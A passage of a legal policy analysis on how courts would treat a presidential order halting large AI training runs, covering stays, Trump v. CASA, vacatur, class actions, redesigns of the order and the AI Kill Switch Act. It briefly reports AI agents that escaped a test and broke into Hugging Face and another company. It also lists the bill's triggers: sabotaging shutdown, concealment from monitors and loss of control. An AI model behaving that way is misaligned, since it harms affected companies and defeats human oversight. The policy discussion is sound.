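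The justices have also refused stays. In December 2025 the Supreme Court (2025) refused one in a case about immigration judges because the government had not shown irreparable harm. The same month the Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois because the government had not identified legal authority for soldiers to enforce the law there. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board after Trump tried to fire her. They found that the government was unlikely to win and did not consider harm. A panel of the D.C. Circuit (2026) doubted that the government suffers irreparable injury every time a court blocks it, and noted that the government had named no concrete harm. The government then took that case to the Supreme Court.

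The government's best recent precedent is *Trump v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided on 24 August 2026. Trump had ordered agencies to compile lists of citizens, prioritize certain election prosecutions and begin work on a postal rule. The Court suspended an injunction against the order, partly because an appeal would end too late for the November elections. The government could make the same argument about a 12-month halt, because it couldn't recover the months lost to an injunction.

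But the election order did not require or forbid anything outside the executive branch, so the Court thought a stay would not concretely harm the states that had sued. Clauses 1 to 3 of the model order, by contrast, ban private companies from certain activities, and a stay would put those bans back in force. The case also makes it riskier to sue early, since the Court said that judges review final rules, not orders to propose them.

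On clause 1, the developer would probably get an injunction, and *Cook* suggests the government could fail to get a stay because its legal case is weak. On clause 3, the strict ultra vires test makes an early win for the developer unlikely. The legal question on clause 2 is close, so the harms could decide it, and recent rulings would then favor the government.

### The tariff timetable

The tariff cases show how little an early win may be worth if a higher court suspends it.

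| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Trump signs the orders for the drug tariffs |
| 2 April | He signs the order for the trade deficit tariffs |
| 28 May | The Court of International Trade rules against both, and the government appeals the same day |
| 29 May | The Federal Circuit temporarily suspends that ruling; a district judge in Washington also rules against the tariffs |
| 10 June | The Federal Circuit extends its stay for the length of the appeal |
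| 29 August | The Federal Circuit rules against the tariffs, 7–4, but delays the effect of its decision |
| 9 September | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* gives the dates of the stays. The Washington judge also suspended his own injunction, so importers still had to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *Update on Parallel Federal Court Cases Reviewing IEEPA* (2025). In August the Federal Circuit vacated the trade court's injunction and sent the question of relief back to that court, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *Supreme Court to Take Up Tariff Case on Expedited Timeline* notes that the ruling against the tariffs then stayed on hold until the Supreme Court decided the case. Although the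 challengers won at both levels, the tariffs remained in force throughout, and the government collected more than $200 billion.

The developer's best argument against a stay like those in the tariff cases is that importers could claim refunds, but no court could give a developer back a lost year. In early March 2026, the Federal Circuit refused the government's request for another 90 days before refund proceedings began, according to Adams and Reese's *Importers Continue to Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.

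The Supreme Court ruled on the deficit tariffs 324 days after the President ordered them. If a President signed the model order on 1 January 2027 and the case moved at the same speed, the ruling would come on 21 November, with 41 days of the halt left. By then, the developer's 100,000 idle chips would have cost it up to $1.56 billion. The tariff case moved unusually quickly, since the Supreme Court agreed to hear it six days after the government asked.

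Even emergency rulings can take months. The government filed its application in *Cook* on 18 September 2025, according to the newsletter Executive Functions, and the justices decided it on 29 June 2026. Cook kept her job in the meantime because the lower court's injunction stayed in force. A developer whose injunction remained in effect that long could likewise keep training.

### If the halt expires first

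Federal courts decide only live disputes. If the order expired, a request for an injunction would become moot because an injunction could no longer help the challenger. The government might also ask a higher court to vacate, or cancel, rulings it had lost. In October 2017, the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's decision against Trump's second travel ban because the ban's 90-day entry restrictions had expired.

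Courts can still decide a dispute after the challenged action has expired if it is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The action must be too short for the courts to finish reviewing it, and the same challenger must reasonably expect to face it again. A 12-month halt easily meets the first condition, because the Supreme Court treated two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). To meet the second, the developer would need evidence that the President might renew the halt, such as his statements about renewing it or his claim that the danger has not passed. The developer should also show that it still plans a training run above the threshold.

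A different rule applies if the government withdraws the order early to avoid losing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Court let a man continue his case after officials took him off the no-fly list, because they had not shown that they would keep him off it. Commerce would similarly have to show that it could not reasonably be expected to revive the halt.

A claim for money also keeps a case alive after the challenged order expires. The 10% global tariff that Trump imposed after *Learning Resources* expired during the government's appeal, but importers could still want refunds. A developer has paid the government nothing, so its only money claim would be for compensation, the kind of claim the gold mine owners lost in *Central Eureka*.

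## Who is protected when a challenger wins

Suppose six American companies, A to F, each plan a training run above 10^27 operations. The model order stops all six, and A and B sue and win while it is still in force. A and B may now train. Whether the other four may also train depends on the remedy the judge orders. The ordinary remedy, an injunction, would leave them halted.

### The ruling in Trump v. CASA

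Before June 2025, a district judge could issue a universal injunction, which barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who had not sued. The Supreme Court largely ended that practice in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* The case arose from Trump's order telling agencies to stop recognizing certain children born in the United States to noncitizens as citizens. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State had each blocked the order for everyone. The government asked the justices to limit the injunctions to the people and states that had sued, but not to decide whether the order was lawful. On 27 June 2025, the Court voted 6–3 to narrow the injunctions to the extent that they were broader than the plaintiffs needed.

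Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, started from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gives federal courts power over suits "in equity", the branch of English law from which injunctions come. In a 1999 case the Court had read the act to authorize only remedies like those that English courts of equity granted in 1789. Barrett found that those courts' injunctions generally protected only the parties to a case. Universal injunctions first appeared in the twentieth century, and judges rarely used them until about 2000. One study she cited counted about 127 between 1963 and 2023, 96 of them under the four Presidents from George W. Bush to Biden.

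The challengers compared the universal injunction to the bill of peace, an old English suit in which one court settled a dispute common to a group, such as a lord's tenants. Barrett answered that those groups were small and cohesive, and that the judgment bound every member whether the group won or lost. The bill of peace developed into the class action, which has strict requirements. In her view, a universal injunction let plaintiffs avoid them.

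The challengers also relied on the principle of complete relief, which lets a court fully repair the harm to the parties before it. Barrett accepted the principle but held that it protects other people only incidentally. If a woman sues a neighbor who plays loud music all night, the judge can help her only by ordering the neighbor to turn it down, which also helps the rest of the street sleep. But only she can go back to court to enforce the order if the music starts again. Protecting a pregnant plaintiff's child from the citizenship order fully repaired her harm, and protecting other women's children would not make her relief more complete.

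The states had a better argument for a broad injunction. Families move, so a state that won an injunction covering only births within its borders would still have to work out which newcomers' children counted as citizens before paying for their benefits. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the states needed a broader injunction. It also left open whether the Constitution forbids universal injunctions, and whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to cancel an agency's rule for everyone.

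### The concurrences and dissents

Justice Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, stressed that a court may give no more than complete relief and may have to give less. He would allow a remedy that also covers nonparties only when it is "all but impossible" to design one that doesn't. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas, warned that states might get around the ruling by suing on behalf of all their residents, and that judges might do so by certifying nationwide classes too easily.

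Justice Kavanaugh said judges can lawfully grant broad relief through class actions and the Administrative Procedure Act if they follow the procedures. He also emphasized that the Supreme Court will usually decide whether a major new policy applies during the years before a final ruling, and he thinks the answer should often be the same nationwide. If the Court left an injunction protecting A in place because the halt was probably unlawful, a judge hearing C's case would have a strong reason to give C the same protection.

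Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that equity has always adapted to new problems. She thought the citizenship order was plainly unconstitutional and feared that a government that kept losing to individual plaintiffs would not appeal, so that it could apply the order to everyone else and the question would never reach the Supreme Court. Jackson wrote separately that the ruling would create a "zone of lawlessness" whose burden would fall mainly on the poor, the uneducated and the unpopular. Barrett accused her of embracing "an imperial Judiciary".

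Neither fear applies well to a halt. C, D, E and F can afford lawyers. A government that lost to A and B would have a strong reason to appeal, because two companies would be doing what it had called too dangerous to allow. Excusing a few families from the citizenship order did little to weaken that policy, whereas a single large training run might defeat the purpose of a halt. The citizenship question did eventually reach the justices, who held the order unconstitutional in *Trump v. Barbara* on 30 June 2026.

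### One year of injunctions

*CASA* reduced the number of broad injunctions less than its language suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found 34 cases in which courts had issued nationwide injunctions in Trump's second term before the ruling, and checked their status a year after the ruling.

| Status on 27 June 2026 | Cases |
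|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in effect | 14 |
| Class injunction in effect instead | 2 |
| Class injunction suspended by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Injunction narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Injunction suspended | 2 |
| Injunction vacated | 5 |
| Agency action vacated instead | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Case dropped by the plaintiffs | 5 |

Only one of the five decisions vacating an injunction relied even partly on *CASA*. In the year after the ruling, courts issued a first nationwide injunction in another 16 cases.

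The researchers counted cases, so several orders in one case count once, and they included temporary restraining orders. They left out injunctions for classes that a judge had already certified, as well as rules that judges had suspended or vacated under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless the judge had also issued an injunction. The count therefore misses plaintiffs who switched to those routes after *CASA*. The fall from 34 cases in five months to 16 in a year may also have other causes, such as there being fewer executive orders to challenge. Trump signed 164 in this term before the ruling and 104 in the year after it.

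Almost every judge who issued one of the 16 later injunctions considered *CASA* and concluded that the plaintiffs needed broad relief. Many of these cases concerned federal grants, the structure of an agency or the handling of government data, where it is hard to limit relief to one plaintiff. Relief from a training ban is easier to limit, since Commerce can enforce the ban against C and leave A alone. A and B would have trouble showing that they need an injunction that also protects their competitors.

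### Cancelling the rule itself

A and B could instead ask the judge to vacate Commerce's rule. Vacatur would stop the rule from binding anyone, and A and B would not have to prove that they need such a broad remedy. Because vacatur is a remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, it is available for clauses 1 and 2 but probably not for clause 3 if Commerce uses export controls. If the President bypassed Commerce and imposed the ban himself, A and B could get only an injunction.

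Section 706 of the act requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law. For decades judges have taken this to mean they should cancel, or vacate, an unlawful rule. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, disputed that reading in *United States v. Texas* (2023). He suggested that "set aside" may mean only that a judge should disregard the rule when deciding the case at hand. He also noted that the act covers remedies in a different section, which mentions injunctions but not vacatur.

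Kavanaugh defends the established reading. He argues that "set aside" already meant to cancel or annul when Congress passed the act in 1946, and that courts have relied on that meaning ever since. Chief Justice Roberts appears to agree. At argument in *Texas*, he called the government's position "fairly radical" and joked that judges on his old court, the D.C. Circuit, used to vacate rules "five times before breakfast".

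New historical work supports Gorsuch. Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (2026) summarizes an article in which the law professor Ilan Wurman traces the phrase "set aside" to two statutes that Congress enacted on the same day in 1938. One of them, the Fair Labor Standards Act, let courts set a regulation aside only "in so far as it is applicable to the petitioner". But Congress left those words out of the Administrative Procedure Act eight years later, and Kavanaugh could cite the omission as evidence for his side.

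A developer that needs quick relief would use section 705, which lets a court postpone a rule's effective date while the case continues. The developer would have to show much the same things as for a preliminary injunction. Section 705 allows postponement "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", so the government can argue that protecting only A and B would prevent all the injury they have proved. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan for everyone in 2016, but in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) it suspended an air pollution rule only for the states and companies that had asked.

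Lower courts have mostly kept the broad remedies since *CASA*. The Congressional Research Service cites 2026 rulings from the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, among others, that refused to extend the decision to class injunctions or to relief under the Administrative Procedure Act. The full Fifth Circuit also upheld the nationwide vacatur of parts of a rule on medical billing, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to reverse it. The government's petition in *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*, filed on 13 October 2026, accepts that the rule was unlawful and challenges only the remedy. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court. Why Regulated Businesses Should Care* (2026), that makes the case a clean test of whether courts can vacate a rule nationwide. The petition was still pending when the firm wrote on 18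 November.

The Supreme Court may address vacatur sooner, in *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, which it agreed to hear on 29 September. The case is about the deportation of migrants to countries where they have no ties. The trial judge declared the rights of a whole class of migrants and set the government's policy aside. The Court will consider whether he had the authority to do so under 8 U.S.C. § 1252(f)(1), an immigration law that limits broad injunctions (*Order List*, 2026). The migrants' lawyers, Adams, Kang and colleagues, argue in *Opposition to Application to Stay* that the law does not mention declarations or vacatur. A ruling on that statute alone would not affect an AI developer.

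But the order also lets the government raise any other questions it considers appropriate, which leaves room for its argument against vacatur in general. In *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About “D.V.D. III”*, the law professor Vladeck calls this a bizarre way to take a case and suspects that some justices have a particular question in mind. The Court is due to hear the case on 9 December, according to Infobae's *La Corte Suprema analizará el 9 de diciembre si la administración Trump* (2026). CBS News expects a decision by summer 2027 (*Supreme Court revives Trump's third-country deportation policy for now*).

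Vacatur will probably survive in some form. Kavanaugh supports it, Roberts seems to, and the three *CASA* dissenters are unlikely to eliminate another broad remedy. That would be five votes, though none of the dissenters has committed to a position on vacatur in a case whose outcome depended on it.

The greater danger to developers is the government's fallback argument that, even if courts may vacate a rule, they should have to decide case by case whether to do so. The D.C. Circuit already leaves some unlawful rules in force while the agency repairs them, after weighing how serious the mistake is and how disruptive vacatur would be. If the judge held that the Defense Production Act does not let the President ban training, Commerce could not repair the rule with a better explanation, so vacatur would be the natural result.

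But if Commerce's only error was failing to justify its choice of 10^27 operations, the government would ask the judge to leave the halt in place while Commerce wrote a better explanation. With a 12-month rule, A and B could then win their case and still be halted for the whole year.

### Whether six companies can form a class

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of a group. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the group must be so large that adding every member to the lawsuit is impracticable, and its members must share a legal or factual question. The people who sue must have claims typical of the group's and must adequately protect the other members' interests. An injunction won by the class protects all its members, who are also bound if the class loses.

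Class actions have been the most visible substitute for the universal injunction. Thirteen days after *CASA*, in *Barbara v. Trump*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of the infants affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for all of them. The *CASA* plaintiffs rewrote their complaint as a class action and won a similar injunction in Maryland. CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* describes how groups challenging Trump's policies have turned to such mechanisms to block them broadly.

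Appeals courts don't accept every class. In January 2026 a Minnesota judge restricted the tactics federal officers could use against people observing or protesting an immigration operation. The order protected a class that no court had certified. The Eighth Circuit suspended it and called it "just a universal injunction by another name".

A to F would probably fail the first requirement. Rule 23 sets no minimum number of members, but courts usually find 40 enough and fewer than about 20 too few. The Supreme Court remarked in *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980) that 15 would be too small. In *In re Modafinil*, a 2016 antitrust case, the Third Circuit overturned the certification of a class of 22 drug buyers and told the trial judge to consider whether they had the means and the motive to join the case as ordinary plaintiffs. Six rich companies with legal departments plainly have both, and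 adding C, D, E and F to the complaint would be quick.

The old bill of peace might have suited them better, since Barrett described its groups as small and cohesive. But she also called its requirements virtually identical to those of Rule 23, so a judge could not use it to get around that rule.

The developers' lawyers could try to enlarge the class by adding cloud companies, data centre owners and start-ups that hope to reach the threshold within the year, but that would create conflicts within the class. Cloud companies face no damages for obeying the halt. A developer that had fallen behind might prefer its rivals to stay halted, and would not want A to represent it. Members of a class seeking only an injunction normally have no right to opt out, so that developer would be bound if A lost.

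Clause 3, by contrast, affects thousands of people, so a class of American businesses whose foreign employees had lost access to a covered model could easily be large enough for class certification. Since vacatur is probably unavailable against export controls, a class injunction would be the main route to broad relief from Clause 3. Challengers would still have to meet the strict ultra vires test.

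### States and trade associations

States could do less against a halt than they did against the citizenship order. After *CASA*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a nationwide injunction that four states had won, and the First Circuit largely did the same in another case. Those states ran benefit programs whose costs depended on every newcomer's citizenship. If a state sued over its public university's planned training run, a judge could repair the harm by allowing that run alone. Lost taxes might call for much wider relief, but they are a weak basis for standing. Most broad injunctions also come from cases without state plaintiffs. The Congressional Research Service found state plaintiffs in 7 of the 34 cases before *CASA* and 3 of the 16 after it.

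A trade association is more promising. It can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case relates to the association's purpose, and the court does not need each member to take part. If A to F belonged to one association, it could seek an injunction covering all six. A developer with large government contracts might like this arrangement, given what happened to Anthropic after its dispute with the Defense Department.

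It would give that developer little cover in practice. In *CASA*, the government objected to injunctions protecting members not named in the complaints, and the Court did not settle the point. WilmerHale expects that if the government wins its case on vacatur, agencies will contest which members benefit. A judge might protect only members that prove they planned a covered run, and in an industry of six companies everyone would know who they were. A seventh developer that joined the association after the ruling would have an even harder time arguing that the injunction covered it.

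### When only two of the six may train

The table shows how a win by A and B would affect the others. G is a seventh developer that decides to attempt a covered run a few months later.

| Remedy | Who may train | Position of G | If the challengers had lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction for the parties | A and B | Halted unless it sues | C to F could still sue |
| Class injunction | A to F | Free if the class includes future developers | C to F would be bound |
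| Vacatur of the rule | Everyone | Free | C to F could still sue |
| Stay under section 705, if universal | Everyone, until the stay ends | Free for the same period | C to F could still sue |

The row for a class injunction applies only if a judge has certified a class, which is unlikely. A party-only injunction is the likely result if the Supreme Court abolishes universal vacatur or the President imposes the halt without acting through the Commerce Department.

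Suppose C waits for A's result, sues the next day and needs 60 days to win its own injunction. If each company had 100,000 chips, A would by then have completed about 52% of its run, and C's idle chips would have cost it about $288 million at the price assumed earlier. If each had a million chips, A would finish in under 12 days, before C was likely to get a hearing on a preliminary injunction.

C can't simply rely on A's victory. A party that has fully argued an issue and lost can normally be barred from arguing it again, even against a new opponent. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court exempted the federal government from that rule, so the government could defend the halt against C with the arguments that failed against A. C would benefit from A's case mainly through precedent. A district judge's opinion binds no other judge, but a published appeals court opinion binds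 every district judge in its circuit. If A won in the Ninth Circuit, C would want to sue there too.

C would do better to join A's lawsuit at the start. Its legal fees would be small compared with the $4.8 million a day it loses on idle chips, and it would get its injunction on the same day as A. If C waited, it would at least have a stronger claim of urgency than A had, because the government could no longer argue that the halt bound every American developer equally. The government would also find it harder to argue that stopping C prevented a catastrophe, since two similar runs would already be under way.

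For these reasons, a party-only injunction would probably free most of the industry from the order within a few months. The order would remain in force longest against developers that were afraid to sue or could not yet prove they planned a covered run.

The government could slow this down by bargaining. Commerce could use clause 4 to offer C permission to train in return for outside audits and a promise to drop its suit, much as it bargained with Anthropic in June 2026. If C to F all settled, they might train under government supervision while A and B, having won, trained without conditions.

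Commerce could offer exceptions to A and B before the judge ruled. If they accepted, their claims might become moot, and C to F would have to start again. A certified class would protect against this tactic, because a class action can continue after the claims of the companies that brought it have ended. Without a class, the simplest protection is to have several plaintiffs, since Commerce would then have to satisfy all of them.

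### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

An injunction that protected only A might be worthless to A if A rents its chips. Clause 1 would no longer stop A from training, but clause 2 would still forbid its cloud company to supply the computing power. Complete relief for A therefore has to cover its supplier. The judge could write this invented order:

> The defendants shall not enforce clause 1 against A or B, or clause 2 against any person for supplying computing power to A or B.

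The court's order follows *CASA* because it protects the cloud company only when the company serves the winning challengers. The company would still have to refuse C. Even Justice Thomas should have no objection, since a sale of computing power has an identifiable customer and the judge can easily separate A's purchases from C's.

The cloud company might hesitate anyway. Like the neighbors in Barrett's example, it would benefit from the injunction but could not enforce it. It would also worry about the consequences if a higher court reversed the ruling. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), two justices disagreed over whether the authorities may punish people for what they did while an injunction protected them, and the Court did not resolve the question. A company that had relied on a court order would have a good defense, but its executives might not want to risk prison to test it. A could reduce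 these risks by bringing its cloud company into the case as a plaintiff or asking Commerce for a written promise not to prosecute.

Chip makers need no such protection, because the model order does not regulate them. If the President also banned chip imports, one importer's win in the Court of International Trade might help other importers. In March 2026 that court held that *CASA* did not limit its order on tariff refunds, because the court has nationwide jurisdiction. But it soon suspended the requirement to comply immediately. The Federal Circuit had taken a narrower view in August 2025, when it vacated the universal injunction against the tariffs.

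The problem is harder when the supplier sues. Suppose a cloud company wins an injunction against clause 2 for itself. It may now sell computing power for a covered run, but it has no buyers because clause 1 still forbids its customers to carry one out. To remedy the company's injury, the judge would have to suspend clause 1 for its customers as well. If those customers included C, D and E, one company's lawsuit would free three developers from the clause even though they had never sued. The government would argue that this amounts to a universal injunction. A cautious judge might limit the relief to contracts the company had signed before the halt.

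Medical providers in the billing case have the same difficulty, as WilmerHale points out. Insurers calculate the amount in dispute, so it is unclear what an order protecting only the doctors would mean in practice. Kavanaugh made a similar point in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), in which a North Dakota truck stop challenged a rule on the debit card fees that banks may charge. The rule did not bind the truck stop, so an injunction against enforcing it on the truck stop would have achieved nothing, and Kavanaugh concluded that only vacatur could help. A chip supplier that sued over sales lost to clause 1 would be in the same position.

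## Writing an order or a statute with better odds

Narrowing the model order can improve its chances in court, but each change lets some dangerous work continue. Narrowing also strengthens the government's evidence and its argument on the balance of harms more than it helps with the government's biggest problem, which is finding a statute that lets a President stop domestic training.

### Redrafting the order in stages

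Commerce could start by citing an incident it can document instead of forecasts about superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that the system that attacked Hugging Face also accessed four other services, and Meta has acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company during a badly configured test. Commerce might bar OpenAI from giving the models involved in the Hugging Face attack any outside network access until an auditor has tested their containment.

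That restriction would match the facts, which is most of what a judge looks for when reviewing an agency's reasons. It might also be too small to count as a major question, but judges consider the power an official claims as well as how he uses it. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court asked whether the same statute would let the government order free grocery deliveries to the sick. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that a President who can switch off one model by "allocating" a data centre can switch off all of them. Commerce should also give OpenAI notice and a chance to reply, since the lack of both helped Anthropic win before Judge Lin. The drawback for safety is that the government has to wait for a failure, and every other developer can go on training.

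To cover models that don't exist yet, a drafter has to name a capability, which is hard to do precisely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists different criteria for the same bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorization. If unauthorized access were enough by itself, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligence.

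An order could instead restrict a specific practice, such as letting a model reach the public internet during training. Inspectors could check for it, OpenAI's September incident supports restricting it, and complying would cost a developer much less than a halt. But a model trained offline might be just as capable, and its developer could connect it to the internet as soon as training ended.

Cutting the halt from 12 months to 90 days helps mainly when a judge weighs the harms. At the price assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 idle chips would lose at most $432 million instead of $1.75 billion. But the halt might delay a dangerous model by much less than 90 days, because engineers could prepare data and run smaller experiments during it.

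Commerce could also stop relying on one statute for the whole order. Each clause should cite the statute that best supports it and have its own findings, because a judge will not combine the word "prohibit" in IEEPA with the broad discretion in the Defense Production Act. The order should also say that if a court strikes down one clause, the others stay in force. Courts usually accept this if the remaining clauses work alone and the agency would have adopted them anyway. In *K Mart Corp. v. Cartier* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down one part of a customs regulation and kept the rest.

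A severability clause does not excuse the agency from explaining itself. The air pollution rule in *Ohio v. EPA* had one, and the Court still faulted the agency's explanation. Commerce would have to explain why a ban on foreign access was worth having while Americans went on training larger models. Its reasons would also have to be consistent. A shortage of chips and a threat from abroad are different justifications, and a challenger would ask which was the real one. The safety risk is that a court strikes down the most important clause.

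The clause on foreign access is the most likely to survive, so a cautious President would issue it first. Commerce went further in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An operator can also need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This is close to applying clause 2 of the model order abroad. Commerce could try attaching a limit on training runs to the licences, though none of this would slow a developer in the United States.

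Contract terms and a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act carry less legal risk because the companies consent, but they don't cover any developer that declines. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in December that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence against her view, though OpenAI chose when to start it and will choose when to end it.

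Whatever the order's design, Commerce should publish its findings with it. Anthropic fairly complained in June that the government's letter gave no details, and a court would want them. Publication carries two risks: a full account of how agents escaped would help the next attacker, and developers could start large runs while officials wrote it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI safety, addresses the first risk by letting the Commerce Secretary redact a published order if he describes and justifies what he removed.

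With these changes, the model order might look like this invented version:

1. No person may release to a foreign person, without a licence, the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations. (Export Control Reform Act)
2. For 90 days, cloud operators shall reserve the computing power that the Secretary of Defense certifies a named program needs, and shall take it first from training runs above 10^27 operations. (Defense Production Act)
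3. No agency may buy a model trained above that threshold unless an outside auditor has tested the developer's containment. (Federal Property and Administrative Services Act)
4. The Secretary of Commerce shall publish findings for each clause. If a court sets aside one clause, the others stay in force.

This version would have a good chance in court, because each clause stays within its statute. But it would not halt much. Clause 2 slows large runs only as far as the military really needs the chips. If the program needed 30% of a developer's 100,000-chip cluster, the run would finish about four weeks late.

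### Four designs compared

The table rates four simpler designs. The incident-specific shutdown is an order to switch off one named system in the United States after it has caused harm.

| Test | Industry-wide ban | Incident-specific shutdown | Foreign-access control | Voluntary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory fit | Poor | Poor, unless the system runs on foreign property or is attacking the country | Good for weights, disputed for remote use | Fair, if holding back counts as helping national defense |
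| Major questions | Probably major | Probably not major, but a judge may look at the power claimed | Doctrine probably gives challengers little help | No compulsion, so little to challenge |
| Evidence | Rests on contested forecasts | Strong, because the incident has happened | Modest, but judges have little power to check it | Officials must make findings before approving the agreement |
| Remedy if challengers win | Vacatur could free the whole industry | The named developer goes free | Probably an injunction for those who sued | Customers or rivals might win antitrust damages |
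| What continues | Runs below the threshold | All other developers' training | All domestic training | Training by companies that don't join |

The incident-specific shutdown has the best evidence and causes the least collateral harm, but it has almost as little statutory support as the industry-wide ban. Congress could provide that support with a short law.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would authorize

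Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of the model order's threshold. The same sum will buy more operations as computing gets cheaper.

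The bill also covers a company only if it offers the system to outsiders and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that could exempt a new model in its first year on sale, when it may be most dangerous. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions by rule, so the department could probably close the gap.

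The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these events had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
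- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The company would then have to respond in proportion to the incident, which could mean cutting off certain users, stopping the system from answering, or shutting it down. The department must also consider milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency points out that the company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not get access to the company's servers.

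The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, compared with $10,000 for breaking a Title I order under the Defense Production Act. The maximum for other violations would be $2 million a day.

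Even a strict judge would accept these words as authority to shut down a deployed system, because Congress would have named the technology, the official, the trigger and the action.

### Whether the bill reaches training

The bill does not mention training, and its heading refers to "deployment corrections". Government lawyers could still try to stretch it to cover training, because an order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that others are possible, and the milder options include reducing a system's computing power. But a model still in training has no outside customers or revenue, and every listed action concerns a system that people are already using. Lieu has also said that slowing AI development is not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Courts give little weight to a sponsor's remarks outside Congress, but the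 bill's text supports the same reading.

The bill would give even less basis for a general halt, because the Secretary may act only against "the covered entity at issue". If company A's system caused an incident, companies B to F could keep operating and training theirs. If Congress passed the bill, a challenger to the model order could also argue that lawmakers had considered the danger and chosen to allow shutdowns after an incident rather than limit training.

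The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could reasonably argue that the breach was no longer red-teaming, which the bill defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, once the agents had broken into another company's servers. The unreleased model is a harder problem, because the definition of a covered company depends on offering the technology to others.

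### The argument over the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that no law now requires developers to be able to stop their own systems. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. Supporters also argue that a reliable way to stop AI systems would help companies sell them to cautious customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the bill but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

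Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that officials could use the kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also warns that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and that a government switch over an information system threatens free speech. Congress abandoned a proposed internet kill switch in 2010 partly over that fear.

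The risk of abuse is the strongest of these objections. The bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario, so a Secretary who disliked a company could use a minor malfunction as a pretext to act against it. Judge Lin found that the government had already retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The requirement of a proportionate response would help the company in court, but perhaps only after weeks offline. The objection about China is weaker, since the bill doesn't restrict training and applies only to systems that earn a great deal of money.

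Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies rather than the government to control the AI kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue* (2026). Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella supports human-controlled switches, but company co-founder Bill Gates calls them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring.

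The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will help set the party's agenda in the new Congress.

### Words that would reach training

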